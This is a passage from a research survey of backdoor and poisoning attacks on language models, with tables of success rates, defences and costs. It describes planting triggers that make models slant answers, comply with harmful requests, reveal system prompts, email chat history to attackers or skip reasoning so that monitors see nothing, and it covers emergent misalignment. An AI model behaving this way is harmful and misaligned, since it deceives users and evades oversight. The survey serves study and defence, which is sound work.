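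Yan and colleagues poisoned the training data of Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model, by replacing 520 of its 52,000 instruction examples (1%). The table shows how often each model produced the payload. They used ChatGPT to grade the sentiment of the answers and a string search to detect the inserted code, a harmless print statement. "Told openly" means that the researchers added the attacker's instruction to the request.

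| Payload | Clean Alpaca | Clean Alpaca, told openly | Backdoored Alpaca | Teacher, told openly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative about Joe Biden | 0% | 11.0% | 44.5% | 44.0% |
| Negative about OpenAI | 6.0% | 21.0% | 72.0% | 76.5% |
| Negative about abortion | 10.0% | 25.5% | 32.0% | 34.0% |
| Positive about abortion | 35.5% | 61.5% | 73.0% | 83.5% |
| Extra line in Python code | 0% | 6.1% | 39.6% | 95.7% |

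The attack's 44.5% success rate would be low for a classifier attack, but it matched the rate of the teacher model, which was given the instruction directly. Some questions about a politician ask for a plain fact or a list of achievements, and a negative answer to these would be a poor one. The success rate for a slant therefore has a ceiling well below 100%, and raising the poisoning rate above 1% did not help. Smaller amounts of poison still had a clear effect, with 52 poisoned examples making 40% of the answers about Biden negative and 26 examples making 26% negative.

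The backdoor had little effect outside its target. Only 3% of answers to Java questions contained the extra line, and the quality of answers to general requests hardly changed. On the target topic, however, GPT-4's rating of the answers about Biden fell from 7.3 to 5.3 out of 10. This suggests filtering training data by quality as a defence. When Yan and colleagues had ChatGPT rate the training examples and discarded the low-rated ones, they removed most of the poisoned examples in most settings.

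In 2026 Li, Liu and colleagues repeated the attack on three newer models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, with mixed results. The code payload worked in 64% to 72% of answers, more often than before. The attack meant to make answers about Biden negative produced no negative answers and about 70% positive ones. The team suspects that GPT-5.1, which wrote the poisoned examples, produced milder text than the original teacher, or that it graded the answers differently.

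Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, considered a company or group that deliberately builds a slanted model and can poison as much of the data as it likes. They scored the negativity of a Llama-2 chat model's answers from 0 to 1. The model without a backdoor scored 0.13. Virtual prompt injection raised the average to between 0.37 and 0.48, but no attempt at a positive slant brought the average below 0.10, because the model was already positive.

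They conclude that topic triggers work better than word triggers for negative bias. The comparison is not quite even, because GPT-4 generated the poisoned text for virtual prompt injection, while Llama-2 itself generated it for the other attacks. For those other attacks, the averages were 0.21 to 0.29 for topic triggers and 0.17 to 0.22 for word triggers, a much smaller gap.

### A universal jailbreak through human feedback

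Each of those slants applies to one subject. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) instead wanted a single word that would make a model comply with any harmful request. Their attacker is an annotator who writes prompts and chooses the better of two answers for preference training.

Honest annotators choose the safer answer, so the reward model $r_\phi(p,x)$ learns to give it a higher score. For each comparison, training reduces the loss

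$$-\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(p,x_{\text{chosen}})-r_\phi(p,x_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

where $p$ is the prompt, $x$ is an answer, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns the difference in scores into a probability. The attacker adds the trigger $\tau$ to some harmful prompts and chooses the more harmful answer. If this works, the trigger reverses the reward model's preference:

$$r_\phi(p,x_{\text{harmful}})<r_\phi(p,x_{\text{safe}}),\qquad r_\phi(p\oplus\tau,x_{\text{harmful}})>r_\phi(p\oplus\tau,x_{\text{safe}})$$

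At this point the attacker has corrupted only the reward model, which users never talk to. The language model $\pi$ learns in the next stage, when reinforcement learning maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi(p)}\big[r_\phi(p,x)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(p)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(p)\big)$$

The language model now generates the answers $x$, and the reward model scores them. In supervised fine-tuning an attacker can supply the harmful answer, but here the language model has to produce one itself before the corrupted reward can reinforce it. The second term makes this harder by penalising the language model for moving away from $\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}$, the version it started from. The trigger also has to appear in the prompts for this stage. Rando and Tramèr assumed that the developer reuses the prompts from the comparisons, as one published training procedure did.

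They simulated the attack on about 42,500 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset by adding a trigger word to some prompts and swapping the chosen and rejected answers. With only 212 poisoned comparisons (0.5%), the reward model scored the safe answer higher in 42.5% of triggered test pairs, down from 73.3%. The table shows the attack's effects through to the finished 7-billion-parameter language model.

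| Poisoned comparisons | Reward model prefers the safe answer, no trigger | Reward model prefers the safe answer, with trigger | Jailbreak in the finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% | No |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% | No |
| 4% | 74.0% | 30.4% | No |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | Yes |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | Yes, stronger |

The attack on the 13-billion-parameter model also required poisoning 5% of the comparisons, or more than 2,000. The reward model's accuracy barely changed between 4% and 5%, so accuracy alone cannot explain the threshold. Rando and Tramèr point out that more poison also makes the reward model more confident in its wrong preferences and puts more triggered prompts into the reinforcement learning stage, which gives the language model more chances to be rewarded for harmful answers. With two passes of reinforcement learning instead of one, the attack worked at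 3%, though less well. It also worked at 3% when restricted to prompts about murder, but that backdoor spread little to other harmful topics.

Rando and Tramèr judged that poisoning 5% of the data was probably impractical for an attacker. They also found that supervised fine-tuning on the same poisoned data did not produce a jailbreak that worked on unseen topics, and they attributed this generalisation to reinforcement learning. Later work showed that supervised fine-tuning alone can be enough, as in the jailbreaks by Li, Huang and colleagues. Li, Liu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama chat model on 440 examples, 20 of which contained the trigger. By their refusal-phrase rule, the model then complied with 82% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and none that didn't.

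Direct preference optimisation trains the language model on the comparisons without a reward model, so poisoned comparisons affect the language model more directly. When Das and colleagues used it to plant a negative slant with 5% poisoned data, the negativity score reached 0.61 for Joe Biden but only 0.20 for OpenAI and 0.17 for abortion. Their attacker also wrote the preferred answers and ran the training, so the experiment does not measure what a dishonest annotator could achieve.

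### Triggers made of meaning and circumstance

Rando and Tramèr's trigger was an odd word at the end of a prompt. A user is unlikely to type such a word by accident, but a reviewer may notice it in the training data. Attackers had already tried to avoid this in earlier text attacks by using less visible triggers, and *Rethinking Reasoning* (2025) lists writing style and sentence structure among these "implicit" triggers. Virtual prompt injection goes further by using the topic the user wants to discuss as the trigger. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) uses one to five ordinary words from a professional field, which may appear anywhere in a question. Using more words makes accidental activation rarer.

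A model with a date as its trigger could behave well throughout testing and change later without any action by the attacker. Researchers at Anthropic demonstrated a simple version in 2024, with a model that wrote vulnerable code or not depending on the year stated in the prompt. Li, Huang and colleagues then tried a year-style trigger with several payloads. Across their four models, it produced wrong sentiment labels in 91% to 100% of cases and jailbreaks in 79% to 93%, but steered the sentiment of free text in only 5% to 13%. They suggest that a number has too little meaning for a model to associate it with a behaviour, but this can't fully explain the low rates, because the same trigger worked well with other payloads.

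Other backdoors activate only after a delay. *Delayed Backdoor Attacks* (2026) uses everyday words as triggers, which would normally reveal a backdoor at once because users type them so often. This backdoor stays dormant for a set period after exposure to the trigger, then succeeds about 99% of the time on four language benchmarks. According to *Cancerous Backdoor Attack* (2026), the method keeps a persistent record of these exposures. A language model's weights do not change between requests, so an attacker who can only poison the data would have nowhere to store that record.

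#### Input length

*MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) used the length of the input as the trigger, regardless of what the text says. Language models process the tokens of an input in parallel and need separate information about their order, so the input's length affects the model's internal computation. The poisoned examples are ordinary texts above a certain length, paired with the output the attacker wants.

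With 90 poisoned examples, the attack succeeded 91.4% of the time on average, and its success rate approached 100% at a poisoning rate of about 5%. These figures are for classification, mainly sorting news articles into four topics, where even a clean model gives the target label about 25% of the time.

Wen and colleagues tested what the model was responding to by changing only the position numbers it received for texts of 30 to 60 tokens, well below the threshold of 90. Adding the same amount to every position made no difference, and the model still gave the target label 24.2% of the time. Doubling the distance between neighbouring tokens raised this to 81.7%, and tripling the distance raised it to 100%. The model had therefore learned to respond to the distances between tokens, which are larger in a longer text.

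The trigger also worked with free text. In one test, the payload made the model reveal its system prompt, the hidden instructions from the developer. With the threshold at 64 tokens, the model revealed it in 15% of cases at 60 tokens and in every case at 67, including system prompts that were not in its training data. A long conversation can set off such a backdoor without the attacker's help. In another test, the payload was a command to email the chat history to the attacker, and the model issued it correctly in 75% of conversations longer than 700 tokens and 1% of those shorter than 500.

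Anyone who thinks to test for a length threshold can find it easily, because every long input activates the backdoor. Wen and colleagues measured clean accuracy only on inputs below the threshold, and they recommend that defenders compare a model's behaviour on similar texts of different lengths.

#### A speaker's voice and later fine-tuning

Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) used a particular person's voice as the trigger in *You Are the Trigger*. They fine-tuned speech-recognition models to replace anything that person says with a fixed sentence, using two minutes of real recordings and 18 minutes of cloned speech. On new recordings, the attack succeeded 90.2% of the time with Whisper-medium and 97.0% with Parakeet, while other speakers set it off in 1.7% and 0% of cases. The trigger doesn't appear in the transcript, which contains only words. The attack also made Whisper less accurate in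 normal use, raising its word error rate on one set of recordings from 6.7% to 13.2%.

In *Finetuning-Activated Backdoors in LLMs*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues built models that appear harmless when released but become malicious after a user fine-tunes them. Fine-tuning is the trigger, so testing the downloaded model beforehand would not reveal the malicious behavior.

### Triggers that never appear in the training data

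Fine-tuning can teach a model more than its examples contain. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without telling the user, and the model then misbehaved on questions unrelated to code. This experiment used no trigger, but a model can generalise in the same way to a trigger that is missing from the fine-tuning data. This is called an inductive backdoor, and searching the data for the trigger would not find it.

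*Inoculation Adapters* (2026) tests for unintended triggers of this kind, which it calls "surprising backdoors". In one set-up, the original system prompt tells the model to write in capital letters. The test prompts include rewordings and negations of that prompt, requests for bold or italic text, and prompts about advertising slogans, which often use capitals. If the behaviour appears under any of these, the model has acquired a trigger that nobody chose.

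An attacker may not want this either, because extra triggers make a backdoor easier to discover. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) treats these extra triggers as a failure of backdoor training. Llama-3.1-8B was fine-tuned on 6,000 conversations containing risky financial advice, each with a trigger as the system message, and then asked questions on other subjects under the trigger and five other system prompts. A training penalty that preserved the model's default behaviour confined the misbehaviour more closely to the trigger. The penalty did not weaken the backdoor. With the trigger present, 61.4% of answers were bad without the penalty and 62.7% with it.

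Both tests use a short list of prompts the researchers thought of. Nobody can list every condition a model might infer, so a clean result does not rule out an inductive backdoor.

### Classifier and generative backdoors compared

The benchmark by Li, Huang and colleagues used the same five attacks for different payloads, which allows a fairly direct comparison. Average success rates across the four models were 96% to 99% for wrong sentiment labels, 83% to 92% for a fixed refusal, and 33% to 57% for steering the sentiment of free text. A fixed refusal was almost as easy to plant as a wrong label, so the difficulty comes from having to fit the payload to each request rather than from writing text instead of a label.

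Who a backdoor harms depends largely on who supplies the trigger. *ConfGuard* (2025) distinguishes backdoors that the attacker activates, which mainly harm the company providing the model, from those that users activate unknowingly by using common words, which mislead those users. A jailbreak can also harm third parties if someone acts on the answer.

| | Classifier | Model that writes text |
|---|---|---|
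| Payload | One label from a known list, usually the same for every input | A slant, insecure code, a harmful answer, a refusal or gibberish, often different for each request |
| Trigger | Usually a pattern, object or rare word that the attacker adds to the input | Any of these, or a topic, date, input length, voice or later fine-tuning, which may occur without the attacker |
| Measurement | Compare the label with the target; the maximum is close to 100% | Search for a fixed text, or use a grader; the maximum for a slant can be far below 100% |
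| Who is harmed | People who rely on the label, such as the passengers of a car that misreads a stop sign | Ordinary users if they set off the trigger themselves; the provider and third parties if the attacker does |

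## Models used by prompting, without fine-tuning, from 2023

Fine-tuning an encoder such as BERT for a single task might weaken its backdoor, but the attacker could also infer from the task which labels to target. Most users of large language models instead rely on in-context learning, describing each task in a prompt, often with a few worked examples.

Kandpal, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models*, point out that good in-context learning requires so much pretraining that almost everybody relies on a model from one of a few providers. They cite more than 100 million ChatGPT users in January 2023. People who only write prompts use the provider's weights unchanged, so a backdoor in those weights at release reaches all of them, whatever their task.

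Prompting creates a new problem for the attacker, however, because users can word the same request in many ways and ask for many other things too. A backdoor for film reviews is of little use if it works only with the attacker's own wording of the request, and users will notice if it leaves the model unable to translate.

### A backdoor for unknown prompts

Kandpal and colleagues turned this problem into three conditions. The attacker chooses a target task $T$, such as judging the sentiment of reviews, along with a trigger $\tau$ and a label $y_b$. The first condition is that the trigger works however the user sets up the task:

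$$\Pr_{(x,y)\sim T}\big[f_\theta\big(p(x\oplus\tau)\big)=y_b\big]\approx 1\quad\text{for every reasonable prompt } p$$

Here $p$ covers everything the user adds to the text: the wording, the words that stand for the labels, and the worked examples. A prompt is reasonable if the model does the task fairly accurately with it, because users would abandon one that failed. The model must also keep its accuracy on clean inputs for the target task and its performance on all other tasks.

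The attacker takes an openly released model with weights $\theta_0$ and fine-tunes it on clean and triggered examples of the target task, all in one prompt format. The training minimises

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\log P_\theta(y\mid p(x))\big]+\gamma\,\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert_2$$

where $D$ is the mixed dataset, in which the triggered examples have the label $y_b$. The second term penalises any move away from the original weights, which protects the model's other abilities. It also made the backdoor less dependent on the prompt. Without the penalty, the trigger did not always work in formats that were absent from the training data.

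Kandpal and colleagues used a random token from the vocabulary as the trigger and placed it at a random point in the text. They tested each backdoor with four worked examples and a prompt format that the poisoned data did not contain. The table gives the attack success rate, with the original model's rate in brackets.

| Target task | GPT-Neo, 1.3 billion parameters | GPT-Neo, 2.7 billion | GPT-J, 6 billion |
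|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (2 labels) | 48% (31%) | 99% (4%) | 100% (3%) |
| News topic (4 labels) | 62% (34%) | 90% (40%) | 59% (10%) |
| Type of question (6 labels) | 59% (1%) | 37% (0%) | 100% (2%) |
| Type of encyclopedia entry (14 labels) | 2% (1%) | 9% (1%) | 81% (3%) |

The largest model had the highest success rate on three of the four tasks. Its success rate was also the least sensitive to wording, staying above 90% with all 12 new prompts for the sentiment task. Three models are too few to establish that success rates rise with size, and the news task did not follow that pattern.

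Across the sentiment prompts, those that gave the best accuracy on clean reviews also tended to give the highest attack success rate. A user who tries several prompts and keeps the most accurate one is therefore likely to pick one that makes the attack more effective.

The attack did less well on the third condition. Kandpal and colleagues report that most of the models kept at least 75% of their performance on other tasks, but the largest model, which was best at learning the backdoors, did not do so on translation. Its German-to-English score, which measures overlap with a human translation, fell from 28.5 to 11.8 with the sentiment backdoor and to about 19 to 21 with the other three. Users might well notice these losses of between 28% and 59%.

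### Removing the backdoor by training or prompting

Further training on ordinary text removed the backdoor in as few as 500 steps, compared with 400,000 for pretraining. In the 2.7-billion-parameter model, training on web text reduced the attack's success rate on sentiment from 97% to 13%, and training on books reduced it to 6%, the same as in the original model. Wikipedia articles worked less well, leaving the rate at 37% and cutting clean accuracy from 93% to 73%. A longer attack did not make the backdoor harder to remove.

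Someone who uses the model through a provider's interface often cannot do this, so Kandpal and colleagues looked for a prompt that would have the same effect. They put the trigger into the prompt's worked examples but kept the correct labels, which suggests that the trigger has no bearing on the label. The attack succeeded less often as more of the examples contained the trigger, though this effect was weaker in larger models. The user must know the trigger to write such a prompt, and the researchers found no defence that worked without that knowledge.

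### Poisoned worked examples

If worked examples can partly switch off a backdoor, they may also be able to create one. In this kind of attack the parameters $\theta$ stay fixed, and the attacker chooses the context $c$ that surrounds the user's input:

$$\min_{c}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(c\oplus x),\,y\big)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(c\oplus x\oplus\tau),\,y_b\big)\Big]$$

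The two terms are the same as in the original definition, but the attacker now minimizes over $c$ instead of $\theta$. This requires no training run or access to the weights.

*Universal Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Jia and colleagues, 2024) presents such an attack, ICLAttack, for text classification. The paper assumes that the attacker sets up the service and writes the worked examples, while users only submit texts. To target the label "negative", the attacker adds an innocuous sentence to some of the negative examples and keeps their correct labels. The model associates the sentence with that label and classifies any text containing it as negative.

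In a second version, the trigger is the phrasing that introduces the label. The attacker uses an unusual phrasing for some negative examples and again for the user's text, so the model gives the target label even though the user's words contain no trigger. This requires control over how the service presents each query. An attacker with that control could interfere more directly, so the first version is a more informative test of in-context learning.

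On film reviews, the first version of the attack succeeded 98.7% of the time with the smallest OPT model (1.3 billion parameters), 85.2% with the 30-billion-parameter model and 98.2% with the 66-billion-parameter one. In the Falcon family, the rate was 96.2% at 7 billion parameters, 93.5% at 40 billion and 86.6% at 180 billion. The attack worked across the whole range of sizes, but larger models were not more susceptible. Clean accuracy usually changed by only a few points.

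Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) got a very different result in *Instruction Backdoor Attacks Against Customized LLMs*, where they poisoned worked examples as a comparison for their own method. Their success rates on six models were between 39.5% and 53%, and an attack with no effect would score about 50%. They poisoned two of the four examples and used a single rare word as the trigger. ICLAttack stayed above 90% only with more than four poisoned examples, and it did better with whole sentences than with rare words.

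The position of the trigger may also matter. In the ICLAttack experiments on OPT-6.7B, the success rate was 99.8% with the trigger sentence at the end of each text, 36.2% at the beginning and 19.8% at random positions. Zhang and colleagues normally put their trigger word at the beginning. Poisoned examples can be enough for an attack to succeed, but success depends heavily on how the attacker writes them.

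### A planted reasoning step

*BadChain* (Xiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack meant to corrupt answers to problems that take several steps, such as school mathematics, rather than simply produce a wrong label. Users often get better answers to such problems with chain-of-thought prompting, in which each worked example includes the reasoning that leads to its answer.

BadChain adds a trigger to some of the example questions in the prompt and an extra step to the end of their worked solutions. In the mathematics tasks, this step multiplies the correct result by 2.1, and the example gives the inflated number as its answer. When the user's question contains the trigger, the model solves the problem, adds the same step and reports the wrong number. The attacker therefore has to alter both the examples and the question. Xiang and colleagues suggest that a dishonest prompt-writing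 service or someone who intercepts the user's messages could do this.

When the researchers changed the answers in the examples but left out the extra step explaining the change, the attack succeeded at most 18.3% of the time. They also asked GPT-4 what the trigger phrase meant. It usually described the operation correctly when the examples included the extra step, but answered that the phrase had no significant role when they did not.

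The results in the table are averages over six tasks, two ways of prompting and two kinds of trigger. The third column counts answers in which the planted step took effect, even if the model had already made a mistake of its own. The last column counts only answers that matched the attacker's target exactly.

| Model | Accuracy without the attack | Planted step took effect | Exact target answer |
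|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 58% | 77% | 38% |
| PaLM 2 | 66% | 87% | 56% |
| GPT-3.5 | 76% | 85% | 64% |
| GPT-4 | 88% | 97% | 83% |

Xiang and colleagues conclude that models with stronger reasoning are more susceptible. The third column broadly supports this, though PaLM 2 was slightly more susceptible than the more accurate GPT-3.5. The last column rises more steeply, partly because a model must solve the problem correctly to reach the attacker's number. Taking a majority vote over ten attempts generally makes answers more accurate, but in 41 of 48 comparisons the planted step took effect at least as often with the vote as without it.

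The position of the trigger mattered here too. Moving it from the end of the question to the middle cut GPT-4's rate from 97% to 6% on one set of mathematics problems, but made little difference on true-or-false questions and a letter puzzle.

Two defences weakened the attack but also lowered accuracy when there was no attack. Shuffling the reasoning steps in the worked examples reduced the attack's success rate on the same mathematics problems from 97% to 37.7%, and lowered accuracy from 91.2% to 83.6%. Shuffling all the words of the reasoning almost eliminated the attack but lowered accuracy to 53.5%.

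### Hidden instructions in customised assistants

An attacker can also write the backdoor rule directly into a model's instructions. Services such as OpenAI's GPTs let people build a customised assistant by writing instructions for an existing model, then share it with others who cannot read those instructions. OpenAI said users had created more than three million GPTs. Zhang and colleagues assume that the builder is the attacker and adds an instruction to give a certain output when the input contains a particular word, has a particular sentence structure or concerns a particular topic.

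All six models tested followed a simple word rule on spam detection every time. In harder settings, success rates differed between models. The table shows the success rate for a word rule in sentiment classification, first with short instructions and then with the rule embedded in a 1,084-word prompt. In the last column, the payload was a fixed number given as the answer to a mathematics problem.

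| Model | Sentiment, 61-word prompt | Sentiment, 1,084-word prompt | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 96.7% | 48.3% | 51.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 89.5% | 39.0% | 12.0% |
| Mixtral-8×7B | 99.8% | 81.1% | 8.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 99.8% | 80.6% | 86.5% |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 100% | 94.0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 99.6% | 99.3% | 91.5% |

Half of the sentiment labels match the target anyway, so with the long prompt the two smallest models in effect stopped following the rule. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to instruction following, because a model that follows a long and complicated prompt more reliably also follows the malicious part of it more reliably. This makes the weakness hard to train away without making the model less useful.

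The platform, unlike the user, can read the instructions. Zhang and colleagues inserted a word rule into 198 real prompts from OpenAI's store and had language models check each sentence for attempts to manipulate the output. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 flagged all the altered prompts, but also wrongly flagged 5.8% and 7.7% of the clean ones, respectively. At the lower rate, checking three million assistants would produce 174,000 false alarms. Users can ask the model to ignore any special instructions, but this reduced the success rate of a word rule on GPT-3.5 only from 99.8% to 98.5%.

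Automatic checks had improved by 2026. In *Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.4 to check the instructions from these older attacks. It caught the explicit rules every time and BadChain in 80% of attempts, with no false alarms on the clean versions. The sample was small, and the clean prompts were less varied than those in a real store. Chen and colleagues also showed that an attacker can use a language model to reword a malicious instruction until it usually passes such a check.

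### Reasoning models and susceptibility

Since late 2024, developers have trained models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 to write out long reasoning before they answer, without the user having to supply worked examples. *Rethinking Reasoning* describes several attacks from 2025 that make this reasoning part of the payload or the trigger:

- Breaking of Thought makes a model skip its reasoning and answer at once when the trigger is present, which tends to make the answer less reliable. One version plants this behaviour through fine-tuning, and another adds text to the end of the prompt and changes no weights.
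- An overthinking backdoor has the opposite payload. The model writes far more reasoning than it needs, and the attacker can adjust the amount through the trigger.
- DarkMind uses a pattern in the model's own reasoning steps as the trigger, so the user's question may contain nothing suspicious.

A monitor that reads the model's reasoning has nothing to check if an attack makes the model skip that reasoning, and it may miss a planted step that fits in with the steps around it. However, the survey notes that attacks which require control over training are often impractical against closed models, and that anyone who inspects a prompt is likely to notice malicious examples in it. Attacks through worked examples also transfer poorly between models and tasks.

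The survey repeats the view that better reasoning makes a model more susceptible, which the evidence from BadChain and from customised assistants supports for models from 2023 and early 2024. In ICLAttack, however, susceptibility did not rise with model size, and newer results are mixed. Chen and colleagues tested the older attacks on Mistral Large 3, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Average success rates over four coding tasks were 36% to 63% for BadChain and 47% to 97% for an explicit word rule. BadChain had averaged 97% on the original GPT-4, a far less capable model, although the tasks were different.

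Their own attack also affected similarly capable models very differently. One payload, which made an assistant report vulnerable code as safe, succeeded 55% to 84% of the time with GPT-5.4 and 5% to 21% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 across four programming languages. The two models were about equally accurate on code without the trigger. The researchers tuned the instructions separately for each model, so the prompts were not identical. Still, the results suggest that a model needs a certain level of ability to follow a hidden rule, and that above this level its susceptibility depends on other factors, perhaps including how its developer trained it to treat suspicious instructions.

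### Is a context-only attack a backdoor?

Researchers disagree about what to call attacks that don't change a model's weights. The survey of backdoor attacks by Zhao and colleagues classes ICLAttack, BadChain and malicious instructions as backdoors without fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues describe the traditional backdoor as a training-time attack, but also call their own method a backdoor because its goals are the same. *Data Poisoning for In-context Learning*, by He, Xu and colleagues, uses "data poisoning" for an attack on worked examples, although the NIST glossary reserves the term for attacks on training data. A narrower usage limits "backdoor" to behaviour stored in the weights and classes all of these attacks as prompt injection.

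The broad usage of "backdoor" fits how the system behaves. An assistant with a hidden rule answers normally until the trigger appears, just as a model with poisoned weights does. Tests on ordinary inputs will miss both, and attack success and clean accuracy can be measured the same way for both. There may be no practical difference for someone who can only query the finished product.

The narrow usage of "backdoor" correctly reflects where the problem is and how to fix it. Xiang and colleagues note that defences applied during training cannot stop BadChain, because it does not affect training, and that most defences applied after training fail because they look for a damaged model. Fine-tuning or pruning a clean model will not remove a malicious sentence from its instructions. Deleting the sentence will, and that is easier than removing a backdoor from the weights.

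"Prompt injection" is also an imperfect label for these attacks. A typical injection comes from untrusted text, but the builder of a customised assistant is the party whose instructions the model is supposed to follow, so a filter that looks for commands in web pages and emails would not catch a malicious rule written by the builder. The term also does not distinguish attacks by how long they last. A malicious chat template, for example, leaves the weights unchanged but comes with the model and affects everyone who uses that copy.

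The distinction between a backdoor in the prompt and one in the weights matters most when deciding what to inspect. A company that writes its own prompts for a downloaded model can check every word of the context but has to trust the weights. A user of somebody else's assistant can see neither the instructions nor the weights. The platform's review covers only the instructions, so an assistant that passes could still have a backdoor in the underlying model.

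## The cost of planting a backdoor in billions of parameters, 2023 to 2026

A company that downloads a model has to trust its weights, and the risk depends partly on how hard it is for an attacker to tamper with them. When models grew to billions of parameters, this difficulty seemed to offer protection. Li, Li and colleagues (2024) wrote in *BadEdit* that existing attacks needed the whole training set and huge computing resources, which made them impractical against large models. The argument has four parts: a larger model takes more computation and memory to train, the attacker has to collect a lot of data, the extra training damages the model's other abilities, and larger models may need more poisoned data.

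### Computation, data and damage

Ordinary training needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter. In a common set-up, the parameter takes 2 bytes, its gradient takes 2, a more precise copy of the parameter takes 4, and the optimiser's two running averages take 8 in total. The table applies this to two model sizes, using graphics processors (GPUs) with 80 GB of memory each.

| | 7 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
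|---|---|---|
| Memory to run the model, at 2 bytes per parameter | 14 GB | 140 GB |
| Memory to train it, at 16 bytes per parameter | 112 GB | 1,120 GB |
| GPUs needed to hold the training memory | 2 | 14 |
| Compute-optimal corpus | 140 billion tokens | 1.4 trillion tokens |

Training also needs memory for the intermediate results from each batch of text, so the total is usually higher. Fine-tuning the larger model on the same data takes ten times as much computation, and pretraining it from scratch takes a hundred times as much because the corpus is also ten times larger.

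Li and colleagues measured the time and memory needed to plant a backdoor in two older models. They fine-tuned all the weights on 67,349 sentences from film reviews, half of them poisoned, using a single GPU. This took 2.2 hours for GPT2-XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, and 4.5 hours for GPT-J, which has 6 billion. GPT-J needed 70 GB of memory, less than the 96 GB predicted by the 16-byte rule, which is only approximate.

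Li and colleagues also varied the amount of data for GPT2-XL. The attack success rate was 73.7% with 15 examples, 89.5% with 150, 97.4% with 1,500 and 99.4% with the full set. They concluded that a reliable backdoor needs thousands of examples, and that collecting them for every new target is impractical. The claim that collection is impractical is the weakest part of their argument, because a language model can write 1,500 examples cheaply, and several of the attacks on instruction tuning used poisoned examples generated this way.

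Damage to the model is a more serious obstacle, because users will not adopt a model that performs badly. After the full fine-tuning, GPT2-XL's score on an unrelated question-answering test fell from 44.5 to 31.6, and GPT-J's from 55.6 to 40.2. Kandpal and colleagues had a similar problem with translation. However, Li and colleagues trained the models only on short film reviews, and such narrow training can make a model forget other skills even without poison. Yan and colleagues mixed their poison into a broad set of instructions, and the quality of general answers hardly changed.

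### Evidence that larger models need more poison

*Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) provides the most direct evidence about model size. The attack's trigger consists of two ordinary words, one in the instruction and one in the text the instruction refers to. The payload should appear only if both words are in their proper places, which makes accidental activation less likely.

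A model trained only on examples with both trigger words tends to react to either one alone. Huang and colleagues therefore added "negative" examples, which contain one of the words, or both in the wrong places, and keep the correct answer. The training loss has one term for clean data, one for poisoned examples and one for negative examples.

The experiment compared three LLaMA models on 16,000 short messages, each labelled with one of six emotions. The backdoor was meant to make the models output the label "joy". The table shows the attack success rate at each poisoning rate.

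| Poisoning rate | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B | LLaMA-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.5% | 15.9% | 16.1% |
| 1% | 28.1% | 70.0% | 50.8% |
| 3% | 100% | 89.9% | 96.5% |
| 5% | 98.3% | 100% | 50.3% |
| 10% | 99.9% | 98.2% | 100% |
| 15% | 100% | 99.7% | 99.8% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that larger models are harder to attack. The success rate peaked at 3% poison for the 7-billion-parameter model, while they report that the 13-billion model needed at least 5% and the 30-billion model at least 10%. These rates correspond to 480, 800 and 1,600 poisoned messages. Each poisoned message came with five negative ones, so the 10% setting added 9,600 altered messages to the 16,000 clean ones.

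The results are too uneven to establish a trend. At a 1% poisoning rate, the smallest model was the hardest to attack. The attack's success rate on the largest model fell from 96.5% to 50.3% when the poisoning rate rose from 3% to 5%, then recovered. Huang and colleagues suspect that the model sometimes learned too much from the negative examples and ignored the trigger. Without that result, the attack's success rate on the 30-billion-parameter model would have come close to saturation at 3%.

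The composite trigger also requires an unusually high poisoning rate. With a single trigger word in the instruction, poisoning 1% of the data was enough to reach a success rate of at least 98% in four of five models with 6 to 7 billion parameters. The fifth, LLaMA-7B, needed 3%. Huang and colleagues did not repeat their comparison of model sizes with this simpler trigger.

In other experiments, larger models were no harder to poison. Hu and colleagues found that their pretraining attack worked better as models grew from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Wan and colleagues had found the same trend for an attack that produced a positive slant. Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size they tested. The LLaMA comparison also used the same training set for all three models, so it cannot show whether a larger model needs a higher proportion of poisoned examples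 or only a greater number of them.

### Who pays for the training

An attacker does not necessarily pay the costs in the first table. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses two ways to hijack coding agents, poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights). A different party pays in each case.

An attacker who contributes data pays only to write the poisoned examples and get them into the dataset, while the developer pays for the training. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, the poisoned examples totaled about 420,000 tokens, whether the model had 600 million parameters or 13 billion. But the attacker cannot choose the training settings, test the result or repair a backdoor that fails.

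An attacker who instead releases a tampered model pays for the tampering but usually not for pretraining, because they can start from an openly released model. Goldberg's *We Backdoored an Open Model in One Day* describes training a backdoor into such a model in a day, with an everyday office request as the trigger.

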